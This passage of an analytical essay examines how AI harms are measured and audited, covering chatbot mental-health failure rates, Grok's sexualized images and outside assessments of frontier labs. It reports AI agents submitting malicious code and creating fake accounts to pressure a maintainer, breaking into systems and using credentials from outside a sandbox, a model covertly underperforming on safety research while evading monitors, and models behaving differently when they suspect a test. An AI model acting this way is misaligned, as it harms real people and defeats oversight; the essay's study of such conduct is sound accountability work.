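| Unflagged, but with high scores | 20,000 | 2,000 | 12 | 120 |
| Everyone else | 976,653 | 5,000 | 0 | 0, but possibly up to 586 |

The estimate is 1,465 cases, or 0.15%. By the rule of three, the last group could raise it to about 0.21%, before accounting for chance variation in the other two groups.

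The missed cases matter even more for judging the chatbot's responses, because a chatbot may miss the same subtle hints as the classifier. Suppose it answers 5% of the 1,350 detected cases badly and half of the 150 missed ones. A company that checks only detected cases would report a failure rate of 5%, but the true rate would be 9.5%.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports such an audit of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The team drew 20,000 conversations at random, and a language model flagged 800 as possibly involving suicide or self-harm. Ash's own safety classifier had caught 456 of those. Clinicians read the other 344 and found 80 real cases that the classifier had missed. In 77 of them, the chatbot itself had pointed the user to crisis services. The remaining three involved self-harm without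 suicidal intent.

Three failures is a rate of 0.015% across all 20,000 conversations, or 0.38% across the 800 that the language model flagged. Stamatis and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because nobody read the other 19,200. If clinicians had read 1,000 of those at random and found no failures, there could still have been up to 58 among the rest. Reading such a sample would have added little work to the study.

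### Outside evidence about ChatGPT

Two weeks before OpenAI released its October figures, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental-health problems. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, asked for proof in a New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*. Adler wanted regular reports, perhaps quarterly, and objected that OpenAI had published its new figures without earlier ones for comparison. His objection is fair for the estimates of distress, since one measurement can't show a trend, but less so for the claims about ChatGPT's responses, which compare two versions.

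Comparable earlier figures may not exist. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, reports that OpenAI's investigators at first looked for problems such as fraud and did not search conversations for signs of distress. If OpenAI still has a sample of old conversations, it could run its current classifiers on them.

In the best-known lawsuit, a family blames ChatGPT for their teenage son's suicide. Adler recounts that the son told ChatGPT he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, and that ChatGPT advised him not to. OpenAI responded in court that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Both accounts can be true, since ChatGPT could give many good responses and still give a terrible one. Neither conflicts with the claimed reduction, because he died in April 2025,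 before GPT-5 was released.

Timing also explains the apparent clash with *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 prompts that showed signs of psychosis and 79 similar prompts that did not. Clinicians rated the responses without knowing which version had written them. The odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for psychotic prompts as for the others in the free version, and 9 times as high in the paid GPT-5. The test took place on August 28 and 29, 2025, five weeks before the update, so it supports OpenAI's view that the old model needed fixing but can't show whether the fix worked.

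Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) overstated the second result by reporting nine times the odds as nine times the "rate". Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of responses to ordinary prompts were inappropriate, the odds would be 0.25. Nine times that is 2.25, which corresponds to 69% of responses, or about 3.5 times the rate.

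Tests of later versions had mixed results. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* excerpts a New York Times investigation, which reports that researchers at the lab found the new model significantly better in simulated crises. In a 116-turn simulation described by 404 Media, GPT-5.2 was also rated safer than GPT-4o. But eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025) reports that British psychologists still got dangerous advice from the free version. These results are compatible with a 65% reduction in bad responses, since 35% would remain. They contradict Altman's "mitigated" if he meant that the problem was solved.

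OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025), an entry in the organization's AI incident monitor, classifies one such test as an incident that had already caused harm. Anyone who counts the monitor's entries would therefore count a test alongside injuries to real users.

OpenAI's later *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the October model, both on the hard test and in a trial with real users, though still better than the August model. OpenAI had low confidence in the trial result because such failures are rare. For example, if 0.07% of users raised a problem and ChatGPT answered 5% of them badly, a trial with a million users would find 35 bad cases. A version that was 20% better would have 28, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

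Since then, OpenAI has mostly published test scores. In July 2026 it gave a new voice model 0.84 for mental health, up from 0.57 for the previous model, but cautioned that the scores did not indicate performance across all real traffic. In September it described GPT-6 Astra as significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests. OpenAI does not appear to have published a second set of weekly estimates using the October 2025 method. ChatGPT passed 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). With that many users, an unchanged rate of 0.15% would mean 1.35 million people instead of 1.2 million, so a newer count of these people would not show a trend without the rate.

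In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients in Tennessee and found 28, or 0.013%, whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. They write that this "converges" with OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The similarity is a coincidence, and the two studies neither confirm nor contradict each other, because they measure different things. The hospital figure covers patients over almost three and a half years, many of whom may never have used a chatbot, and it depends on a clinician asking about AI and writing down the answer. OpenAI's figures cover signs of psychosis in one week, whether or not ChatGPT made anything worse. The more useful finding is that 17 of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, which suggests that doctors should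 ask such patients about chatbot use.

Disputes over teenagers' safety have followed the same pattern. In October 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Days later, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered both a report of failed alerts and OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use. A failed alert disproves a promise that parents will always hear of a crisis, but measuring how often alerts fail requires the number of crises in which OpenAI should have sent one.

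Regulators may be the first to get the share of bad responses that OpenAI left out. Several states have subpoenaed the company over users' safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). States can use subpoenas to demand such data, much as a lawsuit produced the crash data that Tesla said it didn't have.

### Sexualized images made with Grok

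Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted its images publicly on X, so outsiders could draw a random sample of them, which they can't do with private ChatGPT conversations. On December 29, 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photos, and many used it to show people undressed or in bikinis.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced over 11 days. With the help of an AI tool, it classified 12,995 as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample also contained 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children. Scaling these counts to all 4.6 million images gives estimates of 3 million and about 23,000, respectively.

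Sampling error is small for the larger estimate, with a 95% interval of about 1% either way. For the images of children, the interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000. Misclassification could matter more. If the tool wrongly classified 0.2% of the other images as images of children, about 40 of the 101 would be errors. Checking all 101 by hand would remove those errors but would not reveal any images that the tool had missed.

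The New York Times made a separate estimate, described in a copy of its article filed with the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). It ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and another to judge whether an image was sexual, and reviewed a selection by hand. It estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, or 200,000 a day. The Independent reported that the center's total included almost two million images of women, which is about 180,000 a day. Because the two estimates used different samples and classifiers, their agreement makes a large error in either unlikely.

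Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converted the totals into 190 images a minute and one of a child every 41 seconds. Those rates show the scale of the harm but depend on how many people were using Grok. The 65% has a different weakness as a safety measure, because it is a share of the images Grok made and leaves out the requests it refused. Nobody outside xAI knows how many requests Grok refused, so the data can't show how often its safeguards worked.

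The company did not respond with its own count. X's safety account warned that people who prompt Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, as quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The warning placed responsibility on users and gave no indication of how often Grok complied. Musk wrote in mid-January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors from Grok. The estimate of 23,000 doesn't strictly contradict this, since the center also counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualized, but Musk's narrower definition excludes most of what people were complaining about.

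The center also counted images without assessing whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. The 3 million figure is therefore not a count of illegal or even nonconsensual images, although some critics used it as one.

X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical barriers on January 14. Engadget noted that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in images, so a later fall in images on X could mean that users had moved to the app, whose output outsiders can't sample. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still available. That shows a failure to remove images, but outsiders would need to know when each image was made to prove that the restrictions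 on making them had failed.

Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, opened an investigation in January and can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The European Commission opened another later that month. Ofcom (2026) published an update on its case in October, along with a review of how X handles reports of hate and terrorist content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom still had concerns about that content, although X was responding better. No regulator appears to have published its own count of Grok's images. Ofcom judges whether a company has effective systems to protect its users, so it could rule against X without settling whether the total was 2 million or 3 million.

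### Hard tests and ordinary use

Testers write difficult prompts because ordinary ones rarely produce failures. Their results can look alarming beside an average over all traffic, but the two figures are parts of one equation:

failure rate in use = Σ (share of use of each kind × failure rate for that kind)

Suppose 80% of users in crisis say so plainly, 18% only hint at it and 2% try to trick the chatbot. If the chatbot fails 1%, 10% and 60% of these groups, its overall failure rate is 3.8%. A test made up entirely of tricks would give a rate of 60%, and both numbers would be right. Goodall adjusted Tesla's crash rates for road type in the same way. Outsiders can measure each group's failure rate but not the mix of use, which the company could publish in broad categories without revealing anyone's conversations.

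Even tests on the same subject can give very different results. When Stamatis and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on a published set of blatantly unsafe requests, all three responded appropriately almost every time. On another set of self-harm prompts, GPT-5 produced harmful content 12% of the time, GPT-5.1 44% and GPT-5.2 29%. An absolute score on either set means little by itself. The differences between versions are more informative because the prompts stayed the same, and they suggest that GPT-5.1 handled this kind of request worse than GPT-5. Stamatis and colleagues used OpenAI's API, so their results don't reflect ChatGPT's additional safeguards.

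The way testers choose their cases can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI built its hard tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. If two models each fail 10% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated, then on a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one scores 90%, although neither is safer. This effect probably accounts for some of OpenAI's jump from 27% to 92% on mental health. The company says its low initial scores reflect how it chose the cases. Its reported 65% reduction in failures in real traffic is better evidence, if its classifiers are sound.

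*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large the effect can be. It used chats donated by 18 people who had experienced delusions and other psychological harm. The researchers selected 589 stretches in which a chatbot had behaved badly, then had newer models write their own reply at each point. Another model judged whether each reply showed one of 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion.

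In the original chats, which were mostly with GPT-4o, 86.2% of replies showed delusional behavior. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, the share fell to 50.3%, as expected when the worst conversations are selected. GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%. About half of the drop from 86.2% to 15.6% therefore occurred without a newer model. The fairer comparison, between 50.3% and 15.6%, still shows a large improvement.

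Moore and colleagues also found that models respond worse in long conversations. With 350 more of the user's earlier messages in view, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. OpenAI had claimed over 95% reliability in long conversations for its October 2025 models. The definitions of failure differ, because OpenAI illustrated its claim with a test in which users ask for instructions. A reply that neither gives instructions nor discourages self-harm would pass that test but fail Moore and colleagues' test. The automated judge also matched human ratings only 77.9% of the time, which is another reason for caution.

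Donated chats can't supply a failure rate for all users. According to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), the chats used for *DelusionEval* came from people who answered a call for volunteers or belonged to a support group. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) has a larger collection of 185 reports of harm from users and people who know them, but they can't supply that rate either.

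Researchers could fix that by recruiting a random panel of 10,000 ordinary users who agree in advance to donate their chat histories. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, about 15 of them would show signs of suicidal planning in any given week, and a full year of histories would contain far more. People with something to hide might decline to join, so researchers would still need to check the panel against the company's totals. But they could read every reply those 15 people received, which would give outsiders a first estimate of the failure rate that OpenAI has not published. They could then replay the same conversations on each new version, as Moore and colleagues did, to learn whether the rate was falling.

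## Outside assessors with inside access to AI companies

A panel of volunteers could show how a released chatbot behaves in ordinary conversations, but it couldn't show the behavior of models that only a company's staff can use. Some developers now let outside assessors study what happens inside the company. These assessors see far more than the public does, so readers often have to judge their conclusions without seeing the evidence.

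### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The scores included those of unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

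METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The team was not unanimous, and METR said it would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The part of the evidence that readers can see is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The acceleration is a ratio of two slopes:

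acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

METR's main analysis gives 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

The result also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The acceleration depends as much on the earlier rate as on the recent one. If scores now rise by 19 points a year, the acceleration is 1.9 if the earlier rate was 10 points a year, but only 1.4 if it was 13.6 (both earlier rates are invented).

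METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. In informal polls, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. These answers were little help in estimating AI's share, because people who write code faster still have to wait for training runs to finish.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report says Anthropic was withholding "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could name but not describe the categories of evidence it had seen, which include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks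 and forecasts.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish accepted that the redactions would make the work harder for outsiders to verify, but defended them because competitors could use the withheld details to speed up their own research.

This is a better reason for redaction than most claims of trade secrecy, since people who worry about the pace of AI development shouldn't want to publish a guide to speeding it up. But it hides the evidence on the question that matters most for the future, which is whether development will accelerate further. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers it significant that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check that finding because the details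 of the bottlenecks are redacted.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

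The public wording was defensible as arithmetic but misleading, because two is also the level at which Anthropic's safety policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the test is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Readers of only the public version would have thought the company was further from that level than it was.

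METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the report that catastrophic risk from models as of mid-July was low. It disagrees about the warning sign and considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Some of the gap may come from measuring different things. Anthropic's statement was about how much AI speeds up research, whereas METR's estimate of a twofold speedup covers everything that sped up progress, including hiring. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Anthropic's statement could then still have been true in October, even though the overall pace had doubled.

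Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra concluded from the public text that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, while the company's securities filing that week said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. The amendment settles whether Anthropic has now met the threshold, but not whether it should have raised the alarm in August.

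METR (2026) had found a related problem in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low but judged the company's evidence inadequate to show this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, and its summary of the survey counted a missing answer as negative. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A reviewer asked only whether the conclusion was right would have said yes, and the public would not have learned that Anthropic's argument for it was weak.

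### What readers can check

Much of the benchmark result does not depend on private data. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that earlier data gave an acceleration of about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. The internal scores matter more for ruling out a single jump, because the released models' scores alone could also fit a steady trend with one unusually good model. Outsiders can test the internal scores when Anthropic releases the models, but it never releases some of them.

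They have no such check on the 80% attributed to AI. The assessment identifies which findings depended on hidden evidence, so readers can give those findings less weight.

In September, Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the public needs the evidence itself as well as an evaluator's judgment of it. An accountant can audit a company's books because accounting has settled rules. AI companies don't make standardized claims about the risk of losing control of a model, and researchers have no settled method for measuring it, so two competent assessors could read the same files and disagree.

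Anthropic defends confidentiality in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on the grounds that some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. A second assessor could also read the unredacted text and report whether it supports the conclusions. The redactions could expire too, since a training method worth hiding from competitors in November 2026 will probably be much less sensitive two years later.

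Inside access can be useful even when the public never sees the files. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems during hacking tests. It had found them in a search of about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts to give METR, staff noticed a set with internet access that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth break-in, from January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

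The two searches give very different rates. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million. The wider search is better evidence that nobody missed another serious case. But its total is a poor denominator for a failure rate, because it includes a huge number of sessions in which the model had no way to reach anyone's systems.

### The British test that reached real people

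On July 28, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, noticed unusual data leaving its systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI was testing how well frontier models can hack, with internet access and some safeguards switched off. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it.

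AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on October 23 that give compatible accounts of the facts but different counts. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol combined, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts test runs instead, and reports such actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. The counts differ because one run can contain several actions and some of the 19 were by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also writes that the actions "impacted real people and organizations", while AISI found no real-world harm. Both can be right, because dealing with fake accounts can take up a maintainer's time even if the maintainer doesn't accept the code.

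Nine runs in 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%. This rate comes from one hacking exercise with safeguards off, so it can't predict how often customers would see such behavior.

AISI partly blamed its own mistakes. It had set up the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution, and this pushed the models toward more transgressive ideas, Cyber Daily reports. AISI also said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told explicitly not to manipulate people.

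A broken task may explain why a model looked for another route, but not why it chose one that targeted strangers. To investigate this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

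AISI (2026) tested whether Mythos 5 attacked only because it took everyone for a fictional character, which would arguably make it no more malicious than somebody playing a computer game. AISI told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the attack rate didn't fall. The experiment isn't conclusive, because the model may not have believed the message. But a stated belief that makes no difference to behavior is a weak excuse, and Anthropic itself called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation.

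The main disagreement is over why newer Claude models attacked less often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic differ over whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The newer models' output did more often include statements that they were being tested. Customers will benefit if training explains the improvement, but it may disappear outside testing if awareness does.

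### How OpenAI turned anecdotes into a measurement

AISI had recorded what its models did, so it could count the relevant behavior afterwards. OpenAI started with less evidence. Its staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when they used it for safety research. Those impressions could have been misleading, because research often fails for ordinary reasons and people remember the failures that fit a pattern.

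*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published on November 4, 2026, describes a test of the suspicion. OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research, a shortfall of more than a third.

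No employee could have reliably noticed a difference between 10% and 16% from a few projects. A researcher would need roughly 490 graded items under each framing to have an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming the items are independent.

The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, which makes it unlikely that the safety versions were harder or that the graders marked them more strictly. Assessors could test many complaints about AI systems the same way. They would write down the suspected trigger, change only that, keep the tasks and grading the same, and run a system that nobody has complained about as a control.

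A lower score alone doesn't show that a model was hiding anything, so researchers also have to check whether it disclosed that it was holding back. Astra had not disclosed this, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior, so anyone relying on their alerts would have concluded that the problem hardly existed. Open refusals are much easier to count. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found frequent refusals but no confirmed sabotage when AISI tested earlier models on safety research.

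OpenAI linked Astra's shortfall to ethical doubts about the work, and said that openly refusing many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. The shortfall grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behavior, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

How much real safety research suffered depends on which tasks staff gave the model and how often they noticed and redid its work, so the six-point gap is not an estimate of that harm. The tasks were also hard, since the model completed them only 10% to 16% of the time, and the gap on easier work could be larger or smaller.

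### When a model suspects a test

All these tests could mislead if models behave differently when they recognize a test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognize emissions tests, but a language model can recognize a test without anyone intending it to, for instance because the scenario is too neat or the temptation too convenient.

Suppose a model's written reasoning raises the possibility of a test in 960 of 1,000 runs. It misbehaves in 1% of those and in 20% of the other 40. The laboratory sees about 18 failures, or 1.8%. If the model suspects a test in only 5% of real use, its failure rate there is:

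0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 20% ≈ 19%

That is more than ten times the laboratory rate. But if suspicion doesn't affect the model's behavior and it misbehaves in 1% of all runs, the laboratory rate is correct. The share of suspicious runs is the same in both cases, so that share alone can't show whether a test result is wrong.

The 96% in this example is a real measurement from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and the figure comes from AISI's tests, not from customers' use. It could also understate how often the model suspected a test, since a model can recognize a test without writing that it has.

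In Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain the model), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, Help Net Security reported in November. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. The drop is large enough that better training probably explains some of it, but these figures can't show how much.

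Comparing suspicious runs with unsuspicious ones would help, but a suspicion rate of 96% leaves few unsuspicious runs. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 40 of them in the example, by the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 7.5%. Those 40 runs may also be unusual, perhaps because the tasks were too short for the model to reflect on.

Suspicion can also lead laboratory figures to overstate the danger, because a model that decides its targets are fictional may attack when it would have spared people it believed to be real. This is why AISI's attempt to change what Mythos 5 believed was more informative than a count of the remarks in which the model voiced suspicion.

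The better remedy is to measure how models behave during real work, as the West Virginia engineers did when they tested Volkswagen's cars on the road. Developers use their own models heavily, so an assessor could draw a random sample of employees' sessions and count the failures. This count would miss any failures the reviewers didn't recognize, but the model would have no artificial scenario to detect.

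### Who pays, who chooses the evidence and who publishes

An outside assessor needs the company's cooperation to get inside access, and the company has an interest in what the assessor finds. Assessments differ in how much control the company keeps over them.

| | METR on acceleration | METR on misalignment | AISI on its incident | OpenAI on underperformance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | METR's donors; Anthropic gave free tokens | METR's donors | UK government | OpenAI |
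| Who chose the evidence | METR asked, and Anthropic could decline | Anthropic, which supplied one report | AISI | OpenAI |
| Who controlled publication | METR, subject to redactions | Anthropic, which could veto or redact | AISI | OpenAI |

Money seems to be the smaller problem for METR. METR says it relies mainly on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use a significant amount of free computing from AI companies, in the form of tokens. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months (METR, *Updates*), so losing a company's goodwill probably wouldn't threaten its finances.

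Assessors' careers are harder to separate from the companies they assess. One member of the acceleration team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. But few people can judge frontier research, and many of the jobs open to them are at the companies they would be judging.

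METR depends most on access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The cancellation shows that a company can still narrow an assessment partway through, but not that the answer was embarrassing, since METR had not reached a conclusion.

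Anthropic's rules on what outside assessors can publish improved during the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact anything, though Anthropic did neither. On October 15, Anthropic announced that a METR team would get employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

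A company without a veto can't suppress a bad verdict, but it can redact the reasons that would make the verdict persuasive. In NTSB crash investigations, by contrast, the companies involved need the agency's permission to release information. METR's right to say that important evidence is missing is a partial safeguard, and it lets readers see the scale of the November redactions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could say that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

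Assessors also need to return after a model's release, because the company may update the model and users will try things no tester thought of. Anyone with an account can retest the public version, but only the company can supply a version without safeguards or open its internal records. AISI could rerun its scenario and compare Mythos 5 with newer models. METR's new access could allow similar follow-up at Anthropic, but only with the company's consent, whereas European researchers have a legal right to request data from large platforms. A contract could make that consent harder to withdraw by guaranteeing a visit some months after each major release and letting the assessor list publicly the requests the company refused.
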